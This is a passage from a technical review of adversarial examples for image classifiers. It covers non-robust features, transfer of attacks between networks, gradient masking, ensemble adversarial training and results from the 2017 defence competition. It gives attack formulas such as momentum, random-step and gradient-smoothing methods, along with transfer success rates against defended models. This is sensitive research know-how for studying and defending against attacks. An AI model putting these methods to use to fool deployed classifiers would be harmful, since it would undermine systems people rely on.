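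When the researchers blurred the test images or changed their contrast, the medical networks' accuracy fell to only slightly above chance on most of the datasets. The learned patterns thus predict labels well for images produced in the same way as the training images, but much less well for others. Images from two hospitals with different scanners might share fewer of these patterns than two random halves of one dataset, though the researchers tested only artificial changes and did not compare hospitals.

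### From learning to transfer

If shared fragile features cause transfer, architectures that learn the source network's fragile features more easily should also be fooled more often by its adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each one on the shifted-label set built with the ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on unaltered test images. They also trained each one normally and measured how often it misclassified the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

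Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images also misclassified adversarial examples more often. This held when the team counted only errors that gave the attacker's chosen label, which makes general fragility a less likely explanation.

Five data points are few for a correlation, and the team varied only the architecture. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for reasons unrelated to the data. The test also did not compare source and target networks trained on separate samples. Ilyas and colleagues infer that adversarial examples transfer in that case from the fact that independent samples contain the same predictive patterns. The split-MNIST and five-subset experiments show that transfer does occur between such networks, but they did not measure which features the networks shared.

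### Whether robust features leaked into the relabelled data

In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with replies from the paper's authors. One concern was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. For example, a robust feature might equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the labels, but pushing each image slightly towards its new label restores a weak correlation. A network could learn from this weak correlation because there is no stronger robust signal to counteract it.

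Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much accuracy robust features could account for, using ten features from a linear classifier whose robustness can be calculated exactly. A linear model trained on only these features of the random-label set reached 23.5% accuracy. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so robust features account for a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower limit, since a deep network might extract more.

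The same test on the shifted-label set gave 6.81%, which is below chance. In this set, the robust features start out associated with the wrong label, and a small perturbation cannot reverse that. The set was designed partly to rule out leakage, so the argument rests mainly on the 43.7% result rather than the higher 63.3%. Mouton and colleagues assigned target labels at random, so leakage may explain some of their accuracy on tissue slides.

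Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a problem in the formal definition of these features. Suppose a robust feature has a usefulness of 0.5 that no permitted attack can reduce, and an attacker can shift an unrelated feature with zero usefulness by 1. A mixture of 0.8 times the robust feature and 0.6 times the useless one has a usefulness of 0.4, which an attack can lower by 0.6 to −0.2. The mixture therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive value comes from the robust feature.

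In reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that the definition is too broad, since it allows such mixtures of robust and useless features, but argues that the experiment rules them out. An attack on a mixture would reverse only its useless part, so a network trained on the shifted-label set would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong class. It would then fail on real images, but the networks trained in the experiment classified real images successfully.

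### Whether the network merely copied its source

Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 for only two passes through CIFAR-10, used it to label the training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on those images, with their wrong labels, classified 49.7% of test images correctly. In another test, a network trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled could classify MNIST digits with 91.04% accuracy.

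Wallace concludes that the labels pass on what the first network learned, a process called distillation. If a half-trained network tends to label anything on a green background a frog, a second network trained on its mistakes also learns to link green with frogs. On this view, training on relabelled adversarial examples works because it is a special case of copying a model from its errors.

Engstrom and colleagues respond that copying in this sense is what they had proposed. The new network can work well on real images only if the features it copies are useful there. They also point out that the results hold when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot simply be recovering the first one's parameters. This answers the objection to the claim that useful fragile features exist, but a further comment demonstrated that some adversarial examples do not use them.

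### Adversarial examples that neither transfer nor teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built examples that fool one network and no others. The attack minimises:

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes the network f towards predicting the target class t. The second keeps ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, predicting the correct class y. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained network, and separately used them to build a dataset with shifted labels. In the table, transfer means that the new network predicted the target class.

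| Attack on a ResNet-18 | Success on the source | Transfer | Accuracy after training on the shifted-label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, max norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

These examples seem to exploit flaws, which Nakkiran calls bugs, in one particular network. The authors agree that such examples exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that fixing the bugs would leave the useful but fragile features and much of the vulnerability they cause. They also see the result as support for their account of transfer, because the examples lost both their ability to transfer and their usefulness as training data. The new point lies close to the trend when added to the plot of five architectures.

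One objection to that reading is that the second term of the attack may strengthen patterns of the original class, which would teach a classifier the wrong answer in a shifted-label set. Crawford and colleagues' replication also included a random-label version, where patterns of the original class are unrelated to the label. Accuracy there was 11.3%, about the level of guessing, so the examples do appear to contain almost nothing about the target class.

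Nakkiran's results with ordinary attacks also raise a difficulty for the claim in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" that networks can prefer fragile features to robust ones. The paper based this claim on a network that gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2%. In Nakkiran's max-norm version, the network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the correct label only 23.7%. The preference evidently depends on the attack and the training set-up.

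Adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran generated images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule can separate the two classes under perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, perturbations of up to 0.01 per pixel made it misclassify almost all test images.

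### How common the two kinds are

Crawford and colleagues estimated what share of ordinary adversarial examples are bugs. For each network under attack, they trained four copies from different random starting weights. An example was probably a bug if altering the image changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference in output between images of the two classes.

| Max-norm budget | Probable bugs, ordinary network | Probable bugs, adversarially trained network |
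|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only successful attacks, which were much rarer against the adversarially trained network at the smaller budgets. In both columns, bugs become less common as the perturbations get larger. This fits the split-MNIST experiment, where stretching the perturbations made many more examples transfer.

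Because the method identifies bugs by their failure to affect other networks, it cannot show on its own that useful features cause transfer. A separate check, which did not depend on the copies, applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to the images. Afterwards, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label, while 85.7% of the examples built not to transfer returned to the correct label.

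The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its parameters change slightly. It reduced the share of probable bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but did not increase the size of the perturbation needed to alter the network's features. Adversarial training increased that size about fourfold.

### What the fragile features might be

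In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many fragile features are small parts of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than meaningless artefacts. They trained networks on relabelled images, then tested them on images rebuilt to keep only the features a robust network uses. The networks did not fail this test, although they should have if the fragile features had nothing to do with the robust ones.

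Networks trained on random-label CIFAR-10 images scored 21% to 23% on these tests. Leakage could explain that, so the shifted-label version is better evidence. Networks trained on that version scored only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance, but 22% to 24% on nine ImageNet classes, about twice chance. The two kinds of feature therefore seem to be entangled, at least in the larger ImageNet photographs. This would help explain why fragile features reappeared in networks trained on robust datasets.

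Springer and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer better when they are made on a slightly robust network. Adversarially training the source network with perturbations of Euclidean norm up to about 1/16 greatly increased how often its adversarial examples made other architectures output the attacker's chosen label. A little robustness may remove features peculiar to one network while keeping those that many networks share.

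Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features should be called useful. They trained networks on rebuilt images using three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then added a linear classifier to each network and divided its accuracy by that of the same method trained on original images. Across these three methods and ordinary supervised training, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular way of learning.

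This limits the 2019 claim but doesn't refute it, because the original definition only required a feature to predict labels. Two classifiers trained with labels can learn the same shortcut and so be vulnerable to the same adversarial examples. Consistent with this, adversarial examples in Li and colleagues' own tests transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same.

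Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually small, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once so that their effects add up, much as tiny pixel changes do in the linear explanation. On this account, a classifier can learn from relabelled images because the perturbations activate mixtures of useful features.

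In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally meant greater vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition in a ResNet-18 only indirectly, by how accurately a second network reconstructed its activations from a few features at a time. As they had predicted, reconstruction was more accurate for more robust versions. They had no way to change superposition in the ResNet-18 directly, so they could not test whether it makes that network vulnerable.

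## Transfer attacks on models trained with perturbed samples

Random noise is the easiest perturbation to add to training data, but on a 784-pixel image of a digit, it typically changes a linear classifier's score only 1/28 as much as a perturbation of the same size designed to change that score.

Training on many noisy versions of a digit is unlikely to include one nearly as harmful as an aimed perturbation of the same size. Among 100 noisy versions, the most harmful typically moves the score about 9% as far as the aimed perturbation does. The chance that a given version moves it even half as far is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

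Goodfellow and colleagues tested training on randomly perturbed MNIST digits with maxout networks. After ordinary training, a network misclassified 89.4% of fast-gradient examples. A network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel misclassified 86.2%, and one trained on digits with each pixel changed by a random amount between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. All three networks were over 97% confident in their wrong answers.

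Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, ran a similar check on ImageNet with Inception v3, a large image network. With pixel changes of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, the network classified 36.7% of fast-gradient examples correctly after ordinary training. The figure was 32.7% and 31.8% after training on two kinds of noise, and 72.2% after training on adversarial perturbations.

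### Training against a one-step attack

On MNIST, training on aimed perturbations also worked far better than training on noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the maxout network on both fast-gradient examples and unaltered digits, its error rate under that attack fell to 17.9%. Its error rate on unaltered digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was 81.4%, so confidence was a poor guide to those errors.

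Examples computed on the original, undefended network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples computed on the new network itself. An attacker who knows a network's parameters can still use examples from any other network, so this knowledge should never make their best available attack weaker. If transferred examples succeed more often, the direct attack must be missing some of the network's errors. The difference was only 1.7 percentage points in a single comparison, but a larger one later appeared on ImageNet.

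Kurakin and colleagues perturbed half of the images in each batch when training their ImageNet network. They used a one-step attack that moves an image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They varied the size of the perturbation at random because networks trained on one fixed size were robust only to that size. The table shows accuracy when the attack can change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255.

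| Attack computed on the network itself | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| 20 steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 20 steps away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training on perturbed samples almost removed the effect of the one-step attack but gave no useful protection against multi-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues still expected the trained network to resist transferred examples, because the multi-step attacks seemed to transfer poorly. Between two ordinary Inception v3 networks with different random starting weights, 56% to 58% of successful fast-gradient examples transferred, compared with 13% to 15% of those made with many steps towards the least likely class.

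This reasoning had a gap because Kurakin and colleagues had shown that the defended network resisted one-step examples computed on itself, but had not shown that it resisted those computed on other networks.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network trained on fast-gradient examples classified 87.0% of such examples correctly, but only 76.6% of unaltered images. They call this "label leaking". The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and they believe the perturbation is regular enough for the network to infer the label from it.

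*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect even when the attack does not use the correct label. It offers a different explanation, which is that after one-step training a small step along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it.

### How a model can weaken the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why one-step training can fail. The training algorithm solves:

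min over θ of E[L(θ, x′, y)], where x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The parameters θ determine both how the network classifies x′ and what x′ is. This allows two very different solutions. In the intended one, no permitted perturbation causes a high loss:

L(θ, x′, y) ≈ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

In the other, harmful perturbations still exist but the one-step attack misses them:

L(θ, x′, y) ≪ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

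The training loss is low in both cases, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer the first.

A simplified case with one pixel shows how the attack can miss an error. Suppose adding 0.3 of ink to the pixel would cause an error, but very close to the pixel's original value the loss rises slightly as ink is removed. The fast gradient sign method measures the slope at the original value, so it removes 0.3 of ink and ends up where the loss is low. Adding 0.3 of ink would still cause the error, but the attack misses it because of the small bend in the loss.

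This is an example of gradient masking. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow et al., 2018) defines gradient masking as making the gradient useless to an attacker without substantially moving the decision boundary. Some defences do this on purpose, for instance by replacing smooth units with hard thresholds, but adversarial training often does it unintentionally.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found signs of masking in the ImageNet network that the 2016 team had trained. They compared the one-step attack with an iterative attack, which takes many steps, on 1,000 test images. The one-step attack produced on average 19% as much loss as the iterative attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% as much on the defended network. They wrote that the one-step attack came "within" 19% and 7% of the optimum, which would make it stronger on the defended network, but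 they treated the lower number as a sign of a weaker attack.

The directions of the one-step and multi-step perturbations also diverged, with their cosine falling from 0.13 on the ordinary network to 0.02 on the defended one. The average length of the gradient near the image rose from 0.10 to 0.17 rather than shrinking, but the gradient gave less information about where the errors lay.

### What transferred examples revealed

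An attacker can avoid a masked gradient by using another network's gradient. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues computed one-step examples on several ImageNet networks with a perturbation budget of 16 out of 256. The table shows how many of the images each target misclassified, including those it would have misclassified without the perturbation. The team also trained Inception ResNet v2, a larger network, both ways.

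| Target | Unaltered images | Examples computed on the target | Best transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% |

For the ordinary networks, the direct attack is much stronger than transfer, as one would expect. For the defended networks, the order is reversed.

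The direct attack makes training on perturbed samples look more effective than it is. On Inception v3, this training cut the errors added by an attack using the network's own gradient by 90%, from 47.6 percentage points above the error rate on unaltered images to 4.6. It cut the errors added by the best transferred attack by only about a third, from 21.8 points to 14.3.

Perturbations computed on the defended networks also worked poorly against ordinary ones. Those computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused a third network, Inception v4, to misclassify 39.2% of images, while those from the defended Inception v3 caused errors on 31.1%. Training had therefore made the perturbations themselves weaker. If the defended network had only learned to recognise the one-step pattern, its perturbations should have remained harmful to networks that had not learned it.

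The team also designed a direct attack that avoids the bend near the image. It first moves each pixel by α in a random direction and computes the gradient at the new point:

x₁ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x′ = x₁ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x₁, y))

Taking a random step before the gradient step, with α equal to half of ε, raised the defended Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps raised it to 58.3%, so a first step along the network's gradient at the original image was less effective than one in a random direction. However, the randomised examples transferred less well. Those computed on Inception v4 fooled the defended Inception v3 31.4% of the time, compared with 36.3% for examples made without the random step.

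Training on the randomised attack did not solve the problem either. On MNIST, a network trained this way reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against 20-step projected gradient descent.

In other MNIST tests, the severity of masking depended on the architecture. After adversarial training, one convolutional network misclassified 3.7% of the one-step examples computed on itself, but 29.3% of those transferred from another architecture. A fully connected network, which stayed closer to linear, had less masking by the loss measure, but it still misclassified more transferred examples (32.1%) than examples computed on itself (25.5%). Only a network that randomly deleted some input pixels during training misclassified more of its own examples (11.6%) than transferred ones (at most 8.9%), probably because the deletions made the training perturbations more varied.

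### How far the boundary moves

Although masking makes the direct attack fail, a transferred example succeeds if it crosses the target's decision boundary. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues repeated their boundary measurements on MNIST with an adversarially trained target.

Defending the target increased the average gap between its boundary and the undefended source's from 0.32 to 0.63, measured along the source's adversarial direction. The source's boundary is 1.64 from the digit, so the defended target's boundary is typically about 2.27 away, less than half the attack's budget of 5. That distance is a root-mean-square change of only about 0.08 per pixel.

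Training therefore doubled the gap but increased the total distance by only about 16%. These are averages for one source and one training method.

The perturbation budget used in training can greatly affect how well a classifier resists transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a digit classifier trained with a max-norm budget of 0.15 was attacked with a budget of 0.3. It misclassified 10.1% of examples computed on itself, but 38.5% of those computed on a substitute. When training also used 0.3, the error rates fell to 0.9% and 1.3%. One-step training can therefore work against some transferred attacks, at least on MNIST, but a low error rate under direct attack is not enough to show that it has.

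### Training on other models' perturbations

As a remedy, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues propose taking some of the training perturbations from other networks. They call this ensemble adversarial training, although the result is a single network. Before training, the defender chooses a few pretrained networks and keeps their parameters fixed. Each batch then uses one-step perturbations computed either on one of these networks or on the network being trained.

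The network being trained cannot weaken perturbations from the fixed networks by changing the shape of its own loss, so it has to classify the perturbed images correctly. Because adversarial examples transfer, perturbations that fool the fixed networks are likely to fool the new one too. The defender can compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance, which reduces the computation for each batch, but training takes longer overall. Inception v3 needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for one-step training.

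The team trained two versions of Inception v3, one using two fixed networks and the other using three, and an Inception ResNet v2 using two. They tested these models with examples from three networks not used in training: Inception v4 and two versions of ResNet. They ran five attacks on each of the three networks and on all three together, which gave 20 transferred attacks. The last column shows the target's error rate under the most successful of these attacks.

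| Target and training | Unaltered images | One-step attack on the target itself | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
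| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Compared with one-step training, the ensemble method roughly halved the extra errors from the strongest transferred attack. On Inception ResNet v2, they fell from 14.7 percentage points to 6.8. Adding a third fixed network to the Inception v3 version barely improved its resistance to transfer and made the direct attack much more successful. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from using any fixed networks, rather than from using many.

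The method also reduced masking. The one-step attack reached 13% to 18% of the iterative attack's loss on the two Inception v3 versions, compared with 7% after one-step training. But an attacker who knew the networks' parameters could still fool them easily. Multi-step attacks and the randomised one-step attack succeeded about as often as they had after one-step training.

On MNIST, ensemble training helped one architecture more than another. The most effective transferred attack fooled the first 29.3% of the time after one-step training, 17.2% after ensemble training with one fixed network, and 14.5% with three. For the second, a fully connected network, the corresponding rates were 32.5%, 38.6% and 29.8%, so ensemble training with one fixed network made it more vulnerable than one-step training did.

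In all of these experiments, the source networks learned from the same images as the targets. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their attackers slightly stronger than ones who must collect their own sample. The error rates therefore measure protection against other architectures and attacks, and an attacker with separate data might do somewhat worse.

### What the guarantee leaves open

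Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect protection against new attacks. They treat each source of perturbations as a separate distribution of images and borrow a result about models that learn from several distributions and then face another. For a network trained on N perturbed samples from fixed sources, the following holds with probability at least 1 − p:

|R_train − R_new| ≤ D + 2C_N + O(√(ln(1/p)/N))

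R_train is the average loss on the training perturbations, and R_new is the expected loss under a new attack. C_N measures how flexible the class of networks is and shrinks towards zero as N grows. The final term also shrinks with more data.

D measures how differently the old and new attacks affect pairs of networks, and it does not shrink. Any two networks agree at some rate on examples from an old attack and at some rate on examples from the new one. D is the largest difference between these rates over all possible pairs, averaged over the old attacks. If the new attack makes networks disagree in ways that the old ones did not, D can be large, and the bound then gives little information.

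The guarantee therefore depends on how closely future attacks resemble those used in training. All the perturbations in ensemble training came from a one-step method applied to a few networks. Attackers could use other methods, and they soon had an incentive to.

### The 2017 defence competition

In 2017, Google Brain organised a competition for the NIPS machine-learning conference in which teams submitted attacks and defences. The organisers ran every attack against every defence, with the maximum change to any pixel value set between 4 and 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Attacks could not query the defences while computing their examples. Kurakin and colleagues argue in their account of the competition that a contest tests a defence better than an evaluation by the people who proposed it, because independent teams are trying to break it.

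The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 entered as one of the organisers' baselines and came first among 70 submissions in the first development round. It classified 95.3% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. The images were an easy subset, on which the network scored 97.9% without any attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues then released the network's parameters, so later entrants could attack it directly.

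In the final round, the same network came 56th among 107 defences. Its average accuracy was 77.3%, and the most successful attack reduced it to 1.9%. It is unclear how much of the decline came from better transfer, because attackers now had the network's gradient. The winning attack used it, taking gradients from eight networks, including three that were ensemble-trained.

That attack, which *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes, adds a memory of earlier gradients to the usual iterative method. At each step it moves the image along the sign of a running total:

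gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and μ controls how much of the old total remains. Without the running total, an iterative attack tends to find errors specific to the source model. The running total steadies the attack's direction and makes the result more likely to transfer.

Many of the best defences still used the released network. The winner, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), trained another network to remove perturbations before classification and averaged the outputs of four classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained. Its mean accuracy was 95.3%, but one attack reduced this to 11.8%. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered images before passing them to the released network.

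### Stronger attacks from undefended models

A fairer test of transfer uses only undefended source networks, and the defenses eventually failed that test too. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary networks relied on similar regions of an image, while defended networks relied on different ones. A perturbation fitted closely to an ordinary network's gradient might therefore miss the regions that a defended network relies on.

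Their attack looks for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow. However, convolutional networks respond in nearly the same way when an image moves by a few pixels, so the attack can compute one gradient and smooth it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

W is a 15 by 15 grid of weights, largest in the centre. The operation ∗ replaces each gradient entry with a weighted average of its neighbours. This averaging makes the perturbation smoother and less dependent on the source network's fine detail. An iterative attack can apply the same smoothing at each step.

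Dong and colleagues computed adversarial examples on four undefended networks jointly and tested them on the three ensemble-trained networks. They allowed each pixel value to change by at most 16 out of 255 and measured the share of 1,000 competition images that each target network misclassified.

| Attack | Inception v3, two fixed networks | Inception v3, three fixed networks | Inception ResNet v2 |
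|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Fast gradient sign, smoothed | 39.1% | 38.8% | 31.6% |
| Iterative with momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Iterative with momentum, smoothed | 76.4% | 74.4% | 69.6% |
| Iterative with random resizing | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Iterative with random resizing, smoothed | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

The limit on perturbation size was almost exactly the same as in training, so the attack succeeded by finding directions within that limit that the one-step training perturbations had not covered. The source networks were ordinary, and the attack did not use the defended networks' gradients.

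The strongest smoothed attack fooled the defended Inception ResNet v2 37.4% of the time when it was built using Inception v3 alone, and 78.0% of the time when it was built using four networks. In the 2017 evaluation, combining the three held-out networks had not produced a stronger attack than using them individually. That evaluation probably underestimated what a better method could do with several sources.

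The random resizing in the table comes from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). Before computing each gradient, this attack sometimes randomly resizes the image and pads its edges, so the perturbation cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. Against the competition's leading defences and official baselines, it had an average success rate of 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for the competition's winning attack.

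Attack success rates have continued to rise. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports success rates of 89.5%, 90.0% and 82.5% on the same three ensemble-trained networks, for attacks that use only two undefended source networks. These targets are old, so the results are little evidence of how the attacks would fare against newer defences. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, calls for more tests against stronger defences. It also recommends saving adversarial images in an ordinary format such as PNG before testing them, because some studies use unrounded pixel values that an image file would not preserve.

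### Defending against public models only

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) revive training on other models' perturbations, with the narrower aim of defending a private model against an attacker who downloads a public model, computes adversarial examples on it and sends them to the private one. They train the private model on unaltered images and on examples from a few public models, but not on perturbations computed on the private model itself.

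One paper describes the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a source model and an attack method, and the defender picks a target model. In an example with four sources, the researchers first trained four targets, each against one source. When both sides choose randomly among their options with the best probabilities, the target's expected accuracy is 73.0%. A single target trained against all four sources had over 90% accuracy against each.

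Sitawarin and colleagues chose source models mainly by how the public models were trained. For CIFAR-10, they used four sources, an ordinary model and one each trained to resist max-norm attacks, Euclidean attacks, and image corruption such as blur. They used three for ImageNet because suitable models trained to resist Euclidean attacks were hard to find. They attacked the target models using 24 public models and 11 attack methods, and reported accuracy under the worst combination.

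| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst transfer | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, worst transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training against direct attacks | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 62.3%, a difference too small to affect the comparison. The protection extended to attacks from models that were not used to generate training examples, which made up most of the public models in the test. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered images only slightly, whereas the networks built to withstand direct attacks lost 11 to 17 percentage points.

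These results depend on Sitawarin and colleagues' assumptions that the target's parameters and training set are secret, and that the attacker cannot train or fine-tune a model or send the many queries needed to work out the target's behaviour. An attacker breaks these assumptions by training a substitute on the target's answers, as in the attacks on Amazon and Google, or by collecting a separate labelled sample and training a source model on it.

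## Comparisons of many models: which pairs share errors

Comparing two models can show that adversarial examples transfer between them, but not why. Researchers therefore compute adversarial examples on each of many models and test them on every model in the collection. The results form a grid with a row for each source and a column for each target. On the diagonal, the source and target are the same model, so the attack is direct. High error rates across a row mean that the source's examples fool many models, and high error rates down a column mean that the target is vulnerable to examples from many sources. If high rates cluster among models with the same architecture or training method, that shared property may explain the transfer.

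### Adversarially trained sources

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 ImageNet classifiers. Some were convolutional networks and others were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They also downloaded normally trained versions of the same architectures. Testing all 72 models against each other would have taken too long, so they used four small architectures as sources of adversarial examples and eight large ones as targets, each in both versions, for a total of 8 × 16 = 128 pairs.

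The experiment perturbed 2,000 images by up to 16 out of 255 and measured each target's remaining accuracy, so low accuracy means strong transfer. The attack averages the gradient over copies of the image at increasing brightness and keeps a running total from step to step. The table shows average accuracy.

| Targets | Unaltered images | Ordinary sources | Adversarially trained sources |
|---|---|---|---|
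| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained sources were more effective against targets both with and without adversarial training, and the adversarially trained targets had the lowest accuracy. Awad and colleagues conclude that defending one model can endanger others, because each defended model that becomes public gives attackers a better source.

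The defended targets were less accurate under attack partly because they were less accurate to begin with. Examples from adversarially trained sources lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target by about 51 percentage points. Even so, the defended targets were no safer in this experiment. If an attacker picks the most effective of the eight sources for each target, average accuracy falls to 18.3% for the ordinary targets and 7.1% for the defended ones, and the defended version is less accurate for all eight architectures.

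However, the experiment tested the models far outside the range that their training covered. Training used changes of at most 2 out of 255, while the attack's budget was 16. Even a direct attack with a budget of 5 reduced all 36 models to below 13% accuracy.

Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models rely on the same large, meaningful parts of an image. In a photograph of an ostrich, one such model relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while its ordinary counterpart relied on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the body's shape should affect any model that relies on that shape. A few such pictures are not enough to establish this explanation.

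### Transfer rates and actual errors

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses a perturbation budget of 4 out of 255 because larger perturbations can cause errors just by degrading the image. In the earlier tests on X-rays and comics, random noise with a budget of 16 changed about a quarter of a ResNet-50's answers.

The study compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. The defended versions come from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. All eight models classify the 500 test images correctly before the attack, so any error under attack counts as a success for the attacker. The table shows how often plain projected gradient descent fooled the defended models, with direct attacks in bold.

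| Source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | **32.2%** | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | **14.2%** | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | **42.0%** | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | **32.4%** |

On average, a defended target misclassified only 5.8% of the transferred examples. The study also reports a normalised rate, which divides this error by the target's error under a direct attack. ViT-B misclassified 13.6% of the examples computed on Swin-B and 42.0% under a direct attack, which gives a normalised rate of 32%. The average normalised rate over all twelve pairs is about 18%.

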